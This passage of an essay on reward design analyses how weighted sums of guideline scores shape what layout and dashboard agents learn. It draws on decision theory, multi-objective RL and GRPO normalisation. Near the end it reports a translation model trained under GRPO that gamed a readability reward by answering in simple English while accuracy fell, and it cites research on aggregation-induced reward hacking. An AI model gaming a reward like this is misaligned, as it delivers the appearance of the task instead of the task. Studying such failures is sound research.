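Decision analysts have long dealt with the same problem when comparing options on several criteria. The UK government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* credits Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, with the first complete account of the field's methods. Decision analysts too treat a weight as a rate of exchange, which Keeney (2002) calls a value trade-off in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*.

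Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, point out that such a trade-off depends on the scale and range of the scores, whereas importance, as people usually mean it, belongs to the criterion itself. "Paths matter more than balance" is a statement about importance, and it doesn't determine a weight until someone specifies how much of a change in each score is at stake. If a term can range from aᵢ to bᵢ, the most it can change the composite is

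wᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)

In swing weighting, the designer imagines a design with the worst attainable score on every guideline and picks the guideline they would most like to swing from worst to best. They then judge how much each of the other swings is worth compared with that one, and set the weights to match.

Suppose path scores in a set of rooms run from 0.2 to 1, while balance scores run only from 0.5 to 0.7. The designer values going from the lowest to the highest path score twice as much as going from the lowest to the highest balance score. The right weights are then one third for paths and two thirds for balance, even though the designer cares more about paths. With equal weights, the full change in path score would count four times as much as the full change in balance score.

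*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how importance weights can distort a decision when the options differ little on a criterion. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the method scales each criterion so that the best car scores 10 and the worst scores 0, the $200 difference in price is worth the full 10 points before weighting. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points, and the most expensive, which is best on everything else, gets 3.0 (the paper misprints this as 0.3). When Monat corrects the weights for range, the weight on price falls to 0.179 and the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

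People seldom make this correction fully on their own. Monat reviews experiments that used an index on which 0 means no adjustment for range and 1 means full adjustment. Two of the studies found averages of 0.34. How much people adjust depends a great deal on how they are asked for their weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports that weights did not respond to the range when people stated importance directly. Monat gives that study's index as 0.12 for direct statements and 0.62 for swing weighting.

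Monat's solution is to leave the importance weights alone and fix the ends of each scale in advance, at the values the decision-maker would score 0 and 10. For the price of a television, these might be $6,000 and $4,000. A price difference of $150 then changes the score by 0.75 points, whatever the other televisions cost.

This is probably the best defence of premise 2, because a bounded partial reward also has fixed ends. If a score of 0 is equally bad on every guideline, a score of 1 is equally good, and equal steps between them are equally valuable, then unequal influence isn't a fault. A guideline on which all the designs score about the same should have little effect on which one wins.

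But the developer has to choose the formulas with those values in mind, and a common bound doesn't ensure that they did. For example, OID-PPO's pathway score stays far below 1 even when every path is clear. Constants inside a formula can also act as hidden weights. Deganutti and colleagues' colour score is e^(−m/20), where m is a distance, so designs at distances of 10 and 20 differ by 0.24. If the constant were 40 instead of 20, they would differ by 0.17. The colour term would then have over a quarter less effect on that comparison, even though its bound and nominal weight were unchanged.

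### The case for equal weights

Equal weights nevertheless have a good record in psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared them with regression, which fits the weights to past data. The fair comparison is on cases that the regression has not seen:

| What the researchers predicted | Correlation with equal weights | Correlation with fitted weights |
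|---|---|---|
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Fitted weights predicted better than equal weights only on the largest sample. With few cases, regression fits chance patterns in the data, and Dawes suggests that it needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights. Equal weights also predicted better than the average human judge in all three tasks.

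The result is still popular. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's simplest example, which subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex to predict whether they are happy. In the original data, 28 of 30 happy couples had sex at least as often as they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

Equal weights do well partly because different weightings often give similar results. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variances, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, and a positive correlation between X and Y raises it. Dawes concludes that choosing the right variables matters more than weighting them precisely. He also recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome, as when a university wants to admit students who will have fulfilling careers. A developer with a list of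 guidelines and no measurements of designer intent is in much the same position.

The argument relies on several conditions, however. Higher scores on each predictor must predict a better outcome, and Dawes relies on human experts to choose such predictors. The predictors must not be negatively correlated. They must also have a common spread, and Dawes writes that adding incomparable variables without standardising them "would be nonsensical". Finally, the task must be to predict outcomes for existing cases, such as the students in his data, who did not choose their test scores and grades to maximise his formula.

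A developer can standardise the scores, and a list of design guidelines can meet the condition about direction if premise 1 holds. The other two conditions are much harder to meet once an agent starts searching for the best design.

### When an agent searches for the maximum

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepts the mathematics behind equal weights but argues that it applies to predicting outcomes, not to choosing the best option. Only the choice among options on the Pareto front requires weights. With two criteria, an option on the front that scores higher on one criterion always scores lower on the other, even if the two scores are positively correlated among all the options.

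McClelland calculated how the correlation between two criteria affects the accuracy of an equally weighted score. Suppose the correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.89 with the correct one, so it explains about 80% of the variance. If the options lie along a quarter circle, so that x₁² + x₂² = 1, the criteria have a correlation of −0.93, and the equally weighted score explains only 12.4% of the variance.

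Choosing with equal weights loses less value than that figure suggests. On the quarter circle, equal weights select the option that scores 0.71 on both criteria. Under the correct weights, that option is worth 0.71 and the best option is worth 0.79, so the chooser still gets 90% of the available value. The loss depends on how strongly the criteria conflict. If one option is nearly perfect on both, equal weights keep at least 92% of the value whatever the correct weights are. On an almost straight front, where a gain on one criterion means a roughly equal loss on the other, they can lose up to 47%.

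These results assume a continuous range of options, but McClelland also gives examples with real options. In a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, equal weights selected a car that scored 59 points under the Automobile Club of Southern California's weights, while the best car scored 68. Weights based only on the order of importance (11 for the most important attribute, 10 for the next, and so on) selected the best car. A designer who can rank the guidelines but can't put numbers on them may therefore choose better than with equal weights, with little extra work.

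Dawes and McClelland both discuss the Denver police department's choice of handgun ammunition in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree on the weights, so researchers weighted the criteria equally and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively and injured them less than the standard one. Dawes presents this as a success. McClelland calculates that equal weights were adequate if the right weight for stopping effectiveness was below about 0.6, but that at 0.7 the equally weighted choice would have delivered only 65% of the available value. Both can be right, since a compromise can improve on the old option and still be far from the best one.

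Training an agent on an average resembles McClelland's problem more than Dawes's. A random policy produces many designs that are poor in every respect, and the guideline scores of these designs may well be positively correlated. As the agent learns to avoid the easy faults, its designs move closer to the Pareto front, where improving one score means lowering another. The choice of weights therefore matters most near the end of training, when the agent is settling on its final designs.

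### Rescaling by the standard deviation

The obvious remedy for unequal spread is Dawes's own, which is to standardise each score before averaging:

zᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ) / (standard deviation of rᵢ)

In the example with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, this gives each term one third of the variance. It has to happen before averaging. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation after the terms are combined, which leaves their relative influence unchanged.

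Standardising gives each guideline's scores the same spread, regardless of how much the differences matter. Suppose every slide in a batch has readable type, and the standard deviation is 0.01 for readability scores and 0.2 for balance scores. After rescaling, a drop of 0.01 in readability lowers the reward as much as a drop of 0.2 in balance, although no reader would notice the change in readability. Stretching a $200 price difference over the whole scale is the same mistake.

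Standardising also leaves the correlations between terms unchanged, so a concern that two terms measure still counts twice. Principal component analysis, which derives weights from those correlations, can further reduce the influence of a poorly correlated term. Kovacic's *Weighting methods*, training slides from the Joint Research Centre, gives the example of the European Skills Index, which has three parts. With equal weights, the part on matching skills to jobs had a squared correlation of 0.41 with the index, compared with about 0.65 for the other two. Principal component analysis reduced that part's weight to 0.23 and its squared correlation to 0.27. Kovacic warns that a poorly correlated part may still be very important and deserve more weight.

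For a trained agent there is a further difficulty, because the spread changes as the policy changes. Consider two layouts:

| | Clear paths | Visual balance |
|---|---|---|
| Layout A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Layout B | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Early in training, the standard deviations are 0.1 for paths and 0.2 for balance. Layout A leads by 1 standard deviation on paths and trails by 0.5 on balance, so it has the higher standardised average. Later, the agent has learned to produce balanced rooms, and the standard deviation for balance has fallen to 0.05. Layout A now trails by 2 standard deviations on balance, so B has the higher average, even though the layouts and the designer's preferences have not changed.

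The developer could prevent the reversal by calculating the standard deviations at the start and keeping them fixed. The two layouts would then stay in the same order throughout training, but the terms would no longer have equal spread among the designs the agent was producing.

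## Trade-offs that an average hides

The weights in a weighted sum set the rates at which guidelines trade off, and those rates are the same for every design (premise 3). Whatever weights the developer chooses, the sum therefore allows compensation, where a gain on one guideline makes up for a loss on another. This is often harmless, since most designers would give up a little whitespace for better balance. But the sum applies the same rates even when the loss makes the design unusable.

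### Two layouts with the same average

Consider two rooms, each with six scores between −1 and 1:

| | Accessibility | Each of the other five guidelines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout A | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Layout B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under Yoon and colleagues' formula for accessibility, 1 − 2b, furniture covers 95% of the average access area in layout A and 20% in layout B. Layout A looks good, but hardly anyone could open a drawer or pull out a chair in it. Its average score is the same as layout B's, so the reward does not favour B. If one of layout A's good scores rises from 0.9 to 0.96, its average becomes 0.61 and training favours layout A.

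In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call it profile aliasing when different reward profiles receive the same composite reward. In one of their examples, a language model earns separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format, (1, 0, 0), ties with a wrong answer in the right format, (0, 1, 0). GRPO uses only the composite, so it reinforces both equally. Yuan and colleagues stress that this can happen even when every reward measures something worthwhile, in which case the error is in how the developer combined the rewards.

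Any formula that turns six scores into one number will produce ties or near-ties. This aliasing is a fault when the designer would rank the tied designs far apart, but not when the designer is indifferent between them.

A developer who adds guidelines to make the reward more thorough also makes it easier for the agent to ignore any one of them, because each of the other scores has to rise less to make up for it. If one score falls from 1 to −1, the others must rise by 2 in total to restore the average. With six guidelines, that is 0.4 for each of the other five. With twenty, it is about 0.11 for each of the other nineteen.

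An average rules out a serious failure on any one guideline only if it is very high. When six scores have a maximum of 1 and an average of R, the lowest can be 6R − 5 (or −1, if that is higher). Only an average of at least 5/6, or about 0.83, therefore guarantees that no score is negative. OID-PPO's lowest reported reward was 0.746. If every term stayed within its stated bounds, that room could have scored as low as −0.52 on one guideline.

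### An exchange rate that nobody has to state

Layout A ties with layout B because a gain of 0.3 on each of five guidelines offsets a loss of 1.5 on accessibility. Few designers would accept that trade-off if someone described it to them. But a developer can average the scores without describing the trade-off, and a reader of the formula sees only that it weights the guidelines equally.

Deganutti and colleagues defend their average by arguing that the metrics are complementary, not mandatory. This argument is reasonable for colour distance or an aesthetic rating, but less convincing for text accuracy, because a poster with the wrong date is useless however attractive it is.

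*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows what stating the rate can look like. The paper is about search agents, which look up information before answering a question. Their reward adds two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer and one for progress in finding the right material:

R = answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress

The retrieval bonus is at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. With equal weights, a wrong answer after a perfect search would tie with a correct answer after a search that found nothing. The researchers also applied several coefficients to 3,840 saved attempts and measured how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts with different answer scores, using 2,617 such pairs.

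The guarantee covers only the extremes. An answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search still gets a higher reward (0.75) than one that scores 0.7 after a useless search (0.70). Someone might object to this trade-off, but the researchers have made it easy to find.

### When a sum can represent preferences

Under Premise 3, a given improvement on one guideline is worth the same no matter how well the design already meets that guideline. Its worth also doesn't depend on how well the design meets the other guidelines.

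A developer can drop the first assumption and still use a sum, by replacing each score with a curve:

V = v₁(r₁) + v₂(r₂) + … + vₖ(rₖ)

For instance, each curve could subtract the square of the distance from a perfect score of 1. Layout A would then lose 3.66 points and layout B only 0.96, because squaring penalizes one large shortfall more than several small ones.

No choice of curves can remove the second assumption, which rests on a condition that decision theorists call mutual preferential independence. For any subset of the guidelines, the designer's ranking of designs that differ only on that subset must stay the same whatever levels the designs share on the remaining guidelines. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that when at least three guidelines matter and preferences are complete, consistent and continuous, this condition is necessary and sufficient for an additive score.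 In their 1976 book, Keeney and Raiffa turned it into a test that an analyst can carry out by interviewing the decision-maker. The analyst only has to check the guidelines two at a time, which means 15 pairs for a list of six.

Furniture fails this test easily. Suppose two layouts differ only in the clearance in front of a wardrobe and in visual balance:

| | Clearance | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Layout C | 0.9 | 0.5 |
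| Layout D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If people can reach the wardrobe, the designer prefers layout C, which has enough clearance for the wardrobe doors to open properly. If a bed blocks access to the wardrobe in both layouts, nobody can use that clearance, and the designer prefers D for its better balance. In an additive score, the pathway term adds the same amount to C and D in each case, so it cancels out of the comparison. The score therefore ranks C and D in the same order in both cases, and no change to the weights or curves can make it match both of the designer's preferences.

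OID-PPO adds together scores for these two concerns. Its accessibility term gives the maximum score to clear floor in front of a wardrobe even if nobody can get there. The pathway term penalises a blocked route, but it doesn't reduce the agent's reward for clearing space around furniture that people can't reach.

Similar interactions occur in other kinds of design. Large text stays readable at a lower contrast than small text, so the value of extra contrast depends on the type size. In diagrams of points joined by lines, crossing lines are easier to follow if they meet at nearly a right angle, but the angle matters only if there are crossings.

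Ahmed, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *Multicriteria Scalable Graph Drawing via Stochastic Gradient Descent, (SGD)²*, met this problem when they optimised such diagrams with a weighted sum of up to nine criteria. Improving the crossing angles alone did not reliably produce good drawings. Early in the process, when a drawing has many crossings, it could even hinder their removal by moving points in conflicting directions. They recommend giving the angle criterion weight only in the later stages. Their angle formula also handles part of the dependence, because it sums a penalty over every pair of crossing lines and is therefore zero when there are no crossings. A furniture developer could likewise build the dependence into the formula by counting an access area as free only if a person can walk to it.

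Ahmed and colleagues also tested all 36 pairs of criteria on two diagrams, a grid and a tree. Optimising two criteria together gave worse results than optimising them separately for 7 pairs on the grid and 14 on the tree. Such conflict makes a trade-off unavoidable, but it differs from the wardrobe problem because a designer's preferences between two criteria can be perfectly additive even when the criteria compete for the same space. Preferential independence determines whether a sum can describe how the designer would make the trade-off.

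### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum can also fail when the designer has only two guidelines and is willing to adjust the weights. Suppose a desk should stand near the window for daylight and near the bookshelves on the opposite wall. There are three possible positions:

| Position | Daylight | Nearness to shelves |
|---|---|---|
| At the window | 1 | 0 |
| At the shelves | 0 | 1 |
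| Halfway | 0.45 | 0.45 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. A designer might well choose the halfway position, which is the only one that doesn't completely fail either guideline.

No weighted sum will choose it. If the weight on daylight is w and the weight on nearness to the shelves is 1 − w, the three positions score

w, 1 − w and 0.45

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme positions always has the highest weighted average. The halfway position could have the highest average only if it scored more than 0.5 on both guidelines. On a graph of the two scores, it would then lie above the straight line joining the extremes.

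Multi-objective researchers use the term convex hull for the set of options that score highest under some choice of weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine owner with three sites. Two sites yield one mineral each, and the third yields some of both but less overall. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but that site may lie off the hull. According to the survey, a weighted sum is right when the owner sells the minerals at market prices. Each mineral then brings in the same money per kilo however much the owner has already mined. Designers have no market where they can trade surplus daylight for shorter walks to the shelves.

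*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains why varying the weights reaches every part of the Pareto front only if the front is convex. For rewards, which an agent maximises, this means the front must have no dents.

They also explain why evenly spaced weights tend to produce unevenly spaced solutions even on a convex front. The chosen point depends on the front's slope, and on a nearly straight front the slope hardly changes. Take a front on which a first score of x allows a second score of

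y = 1 − 0.8x − 0.2x²

With equal weights, the best point is (0.5, 0.55). With a weight of 0.55 on the first score, the best point is (1, 0), and with a weight of 0.44 it is (0, 1). A compromise on this front is best only if the weight falls within a band about 0.1 wide. This is one way a small change in weights can transform an agent's behaviour.

It is less clear how often real fronts have dents. Researchers have debated this for multi-task learning, where one neural network learns several tasks and the error on each task is a separate objective. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that in convex problems, trying different weights is enough to explore the whole front, and no algorithm can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that, in general, weighted sums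 can't reach every Pareto optimum, and that even two-layer linear networks can create gaps. It also calls for a theory of why weighted sums work as well as they do in practice.

Dents seem likely in furniture layout because many choices are either-or, such as which way a bed faces or which of two opposite walls a wardrobe stands against. Intermediate placements are often worse than either option.

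### One room is not an average of rooms

One reply to the desk example is that an agent doesn't have to choose the same position every time. If it tosses a coin between the window and the shelves, its expected profile is (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both guidelines than the halfway position. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) reports more generally that random mixtures of policies on the convex hull are enough to cover the whole Pareto front. On this view, the dent disappears and a weighted sum misses nothing important.

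But someone who wants one desk in one room never gets (0.5, 0.5). The coin toss gives them (1, 0) or (0, 1), each a complete failure on one guideline. Whether the mixture is any use depends on whether the designer judges the average result or each result. If u is the designer's utility for a reward profile r, there are two quantities to maximise:

- The utility of the expected profile is u(E[r]), known as the scalarised expected return.
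- The expected utility of each profile is E[u(r)], known as the expected scalarised return.

Suppose the designer values a room by its lowest score:

| Policy | Utility of the expected profile | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always halfway | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The coin toss is better when judged by the utility of the expected profile, but its expected utility is 0 because every room it produces has a lowest score of 0. The two quantities are equal for any weighted sum, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Under a plain average, both columns would show 0.5 for the coin toss and 0.45 for the halfway position. A developer who averages the guidelines therefore never has to decide which quantity matters, although the decision is crucial for one finished room.

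*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats the multi-objective survey's rule of thumb that the utility of the expected profile is appropriate if someone will use the policy many times and the returns accumulate, and that expected utility is appropriate otherwise. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) contrasts traffic lights, which must route traffic well over many runs, with neural architecture search, which researchers run once. The *Practical Guide* gives the example of medical treatment, where patients care about their own outcomes and would probably object to a random choice of medicines.

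Interior design is closer to the medical case. Even if a company furnishes 10,000 rooms with the same agent, each client lives in only one of them, and a well-lit desk in one flat doesn't help a client with a badly lit desk in another. The company could easily overlook this problem, because the mean score over all the rooms would be 0.5 for each guideline. To notice it, the company would have to count the rooms that fail a guideline.

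### Whether one number is enough

These examples raise the question of whether a single reward can express what a designer wants. Researchers have debated a much broader version of that question. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for instance, needs perception, memory and planning. Their reward is a scalar, though it can be a weighted combination of objectives.

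*Scalar reward is not enough* replies that weighted combinations restrict the solutions an agent can find, because no weights give the highest score to solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front. It adds that a scalar cannot represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic ordering, in which each objective matters only to break ties on the ones before it. It also argues that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change and can report which trade-off it made, whereas an agent with a single score can report little more than that its action scored highest.

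A single number can reproduce the lexicographic order in the example if software records the scores of finished designs in steps, though not if the scores vary continuously. Suppose reachability and balance are each recorded from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A weight of 101 on reachability and 1 on balance then reproduces the order exactly, because the smallest step in reachability adds 1.01 and balance can add at most 1. These weights are far from the equal weights of a simple average.

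Continuity is one of the axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Suppose a designer ranks a beautiful room above a plain one, and a plain one above a room with an unreachable bed. The designer must then value some gamble between the beautiful room and the room with the unreachable bed exactly as much as the plain room for certain. A designer who refuses any risk of an unreachable bed, however small, violates this axiom. The paper acknowledges that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but only by violating at least one of its axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* draws a more cautious conclusion from the same axioms and asks researchers to stay open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

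If a designer's preferences are consistent, a single scalar reward can usually represent them, though it may not be the average of the guideline scores. Silver and colleagues note that one can in principle choose a reward to encode any behaviour. For example, a reward of 1 for one particular room and 0 for every other room would make an agent produce that room, but writing that reward requires already having the design.

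The best theoretical argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. If a scalar reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on their expected returns on several objectives, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. Apart from trivial cases, no scalar reward can rank policies by the lowest of these returns or by how many of them meet their thresholds.

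When applied to guidelines instead of people, the argument requires a designer to be indifferent between two gambles whenever their expected scores match on every guideline. With two guidelines, a coin toss between a room that scores (1, 0) and one that scores (0, 1) would have to be as good as a room certain to score (0.5, 0.5). A designer who needs a single room that balances both guidelines rejects that, so the argument gives them no reason to use a weighted sum.

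Skalse and Abate's theorem also leaves room for a better scalar reward for such a designer, because it concerns rankings of expected returns, not judgements of finished designs. If the agent is rewarded only at the end, the developer can calculate that reward from the finished room's guideline scores with any formula, such as taking the lowest score, and train the agent with a standard algorithm. Under the lowest-score formula, the halfway desk earns 0.45 and the two extremes earn 0. Skalse and Abate accept that such a reward can be constructed for tasks that branch like a tree and never return to an earlier state, but they object that constructing it takes detailed knowledge of the environment. That objection is weaker here because the developer's software already calculates every guideline score.

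However, the timing of the reward matters. If the agent receives the lowest score as its reward after each placement, the return adds those scores together, so a good score for a half-empty room can compensate for a bad score for the finished room.

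## Saturated and dominated terms

Guidelines can trade off against one another only while their scores can still change. Premise 4 is that every partial reward still gives a signal where the optimiser is working. For that, the designs the agent currently produces must score differently on the term, and the differences must be large enough to affect which design wins. A term can fall short in four ways:

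- **It has reached its ceiling.** Li, Petrangeli and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Layout Designers*, train a language model to lay out posters, and one of its three partial rewards is for format. A response earns 0.1 if a required part is missing, 0.2 if software can't read the layout, 0.5 if the layout has the wrong elements, and 1 if everything is in order. Once every response earns 1, the term no longer separates them.
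- **It is constant by construction.** OID-PPO's angle factor equals 1 for every layout the agent can produce, because the agent only makes quarter turns.
- **It is on the flat part of its curve.** Deganutti and colleagues score two measures of visual difference, LPIPS and DreamSim, with the same formula as colour distance, e^(−m/20). Colour distances can reach 20 or more, but these two usually stay between 0 and about 1, where the printed formula gives scores from 0.95 to 1. The reported averages are much lower, about 0.3 and 0.5, so the code probably rescales the distances first.
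- **It varies, but other terms outweigh it.** Li and colleagues give format a weight of 0.1 and layout quality a weight of 0.8. Leaving an element off the poster lowers the format score from 1 to 0.5, which costs 0.05. A rise of just over 0.06 in layout quality repays that, and a poster with fewer elements has fewer collisions. (The third term, for similarity to a human designer's layout, may fall a little too.)

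A term reaching its ceiling is often a sign of success, and it can still be useful afterward. If the agent later produces a poster with a missing element, the format score drops and training discourages the omission. A term that is constant by construction can't discourage mistakes this way because its score never changes.

The ceiling may also be well below the stated bound. Deganutti and colleagues calculate that their composite can't exceed 0.758, because even the reference design doesn't get the maximum score on some of the visual measures. With the stronger of their two main image generators, text accuracy was 0.870 before training and 0.869 after it. They describe it as already at its ceiling, which a developer who looks only for scores of 1 would miss.

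### What a constant does to the reward

Adding a constant c to the reward of every design leaves the difference between any two designs unchanged:

(R(A) + c) − (R(B) + c) = R(A) − R(B)

Terms stuck at 1 raise the reported score without changing the agent's preferences. Suppose three of six terms are stuck at 1 and the other three average 0.2. The composite is 0.6, which looks respectable. Without the three constant terms, it would be 0.2, and the designs would rank in the same order.

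*Goldilocks RL* (2026) includes a short proof that, in GRPO, an extra reward no longer affects the policy update once it has become constant. This may not hold when an agent receives a reward at every step and can choose when to stop. A constant reward of 0.5 per step adds 5 to an episode of ten steps and 10 to an episode of twenty, so it encourages the agent to keep going.

### DashBot and the price of one more chart

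In *DashBot*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an early system that turned guidelines for data dashboards into rewards. They first studied 90 popular dashboards made with Tableau and Power BI. Most had three to six views and two or three chart types.

The agent builds a dashboard by adding and removing charts, or by changing the key column of data that all the charts share. Its reward after each action is the change in the dashboard's score. Rewards are not discounted, so they add up to the final score minus the initial one, and a longer episode does not by itself increase the total.

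The score is a weighted sum:

0.33 × (chart diversity + column diversity + parsimony) + 0.1 × (insight points)

If a dashboard uses c of the C available chart types, its chart diversity is

1 − e^(−αc/C)

where α controls how quickly the curve flattens. The system offers four chart types. With α = 4, taken as an illustration, each new type adds less than the one before:

| Chart type added | Rise in chart diversity | Rise in the composite |
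|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Deng and colleagues chose diminishing returns because dashboards that mix many kinds of chart are harder to read. The weak signal after the third type is therefore partly intended. However, the curve never turns downwards, so this term can't discourage a fourth type.

Insight points can outweigh the other terms because their total has no fixed cap, while the three presentation terms together can add at most 0.99 to the composite. A finding about one column, such as its distribution, earns 1 point. A finding about two columns, such as a correlation, earns 2, and one that links several columns earns 3. Each point adds 0.1 to the composite.

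Parsimony is the term that should keep the dashboard small. It rises to 1 at the best number of charts and falls to 0 at the maximum, so going from the best number to the maximum costs 0.33. Two double-column insights repay that with 0.4. If the best number is five and the maximum is ten, the extra charts cost the following amounts:

| Chart added | Cost in the parsimony term, after weighting |
|---|---|
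| Sixth | 0.02 |
| Seventh | 0.05 |
| Eighth | 0.07 |
| Ninth | 0.09 |
| Tenth | 0.10 |

A chart that reveals a new correlation adds 0.2, which is more than any of these penalties. As long as the agent keeps finding correlations, the parsimony term is never large enough to make stopping the better choice.

The number of insights may also grow faster than the number of charts, because two correlations that share the key column earn a further 3 points as a multiple-column insight. One example dashboard in the paper has four charts relating a car's horsepower to other measurements. If all four count as correlations and every pair earns the extra points, the correlations contribute 0.8 and the six pairs contribute 1.8. The total of 2.6 is over two and a half times the maximum for all three presentation terms.

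In practice, the dashboards were similar to human-made ones, averaging 5.42 charts and 2.81 chart types. It is hard to know whether the parsimony term kept them small, because the system also capped the number of charts and counted correlations only above a threshold. Deng and colleagues tested changes to the learning algorithm and the network but did not retrain the agent without individual reward terms.

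They set their weights by experiment and at first also subtracted a large penalty for invalid charts. The agent made fewer of these, but balancing the penalty against the other rewards became "another critical problem", and the agent's return eventually fell. They solved this by blocking invalid choices, so that no number of insights could make up for an invalid chart.

Ten people who work with data then compared DashBot's dashboards with those of an earlier system, MultiVision. DashBot won 78% of the ratings for overall quality, 88% for insight and 76% for aesthetics. Participants praised its variety of chart types and column combinations, and none of those quoted complained about too many charts. These results are encouraging, but the two systems differ in too many ways to tell from the ratings whether the weights were right.

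### How GRPO converts rewards into updates

In DashBot, one can compare terms by working out what each change to a design is worth. Under GRPO, a term's effect also depends on which outputs happen to be in the same group. The algorithm compares each output's composite reward R with the rest of its group, and the result for output j is called its advantage:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

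Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The usual version applies the same advantage to every token, or fragment of text, in an output, so the tokens that produce a slide's good type get the same advantage as those that produce its poor balance.

Here is a group of four layouts with three equally weighted terms. The last column is for the alternative method described below.

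| Layout | Readability | Balance | Alignment | Average | GRPO advantage | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | −1.51 | −2.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 0.77 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.13 |

Readability is the same for all four layouts, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Alignment varies, but balance varies over five times as much and determines the layouts' ranking. GRPO reinforces layout D most strongly, even though D has the worst alignment in the group.

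Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this result. For a very large group, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the term's standard deviation, σ is that of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. For independent terms this reduces to σᵢ/σ, so the most variable term has the strongest correlation with the advantage. In the table, the correlation is 0.98 for balance and −0.03 for alignment.

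A term can also vary a lot without being informative. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO on a simple task with 50 actions and three rewards. All three rewards reflected the same underlying value of an action, but with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. The second reward also fell slightly whenever the first rose. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated the advantage.

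### Normalising each term separately

The obvious change is to standardise each term within the group before adding them up:

Aⱼ = w₁z₁ⱼ + w₂z₂ⱼ + … + wₖzₖⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is output j's standardised score on term i. Ichihara and colleagues call their version MO-GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea and then normalises the result again across the whole training batch, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

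In the table, layout C now has the highest advantage because it is above average on both balance and alignment. Each of these terms has a correlation of 0.63 with the advantage. Separate normalisation restores the influence of a term that the others had outweighed.

Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readable Japanese. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to answer in simple English, which the readability formula scored highly. A separate language model acting as judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 68.8%, and neither score fell.

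A follow-up on Chinese translation suggests that the readability formula was as much to blame as the normalisation:

| Training method | Judge's preference, original formula | Judge's preference, with a penalty for non-Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Fixing that one term made GRPO almost as good as MO-GRPO. In the Japanese task, fixed means and standard deviations from older translation data also prevented the problem, so recalculating them for every group doesn't seem essential.

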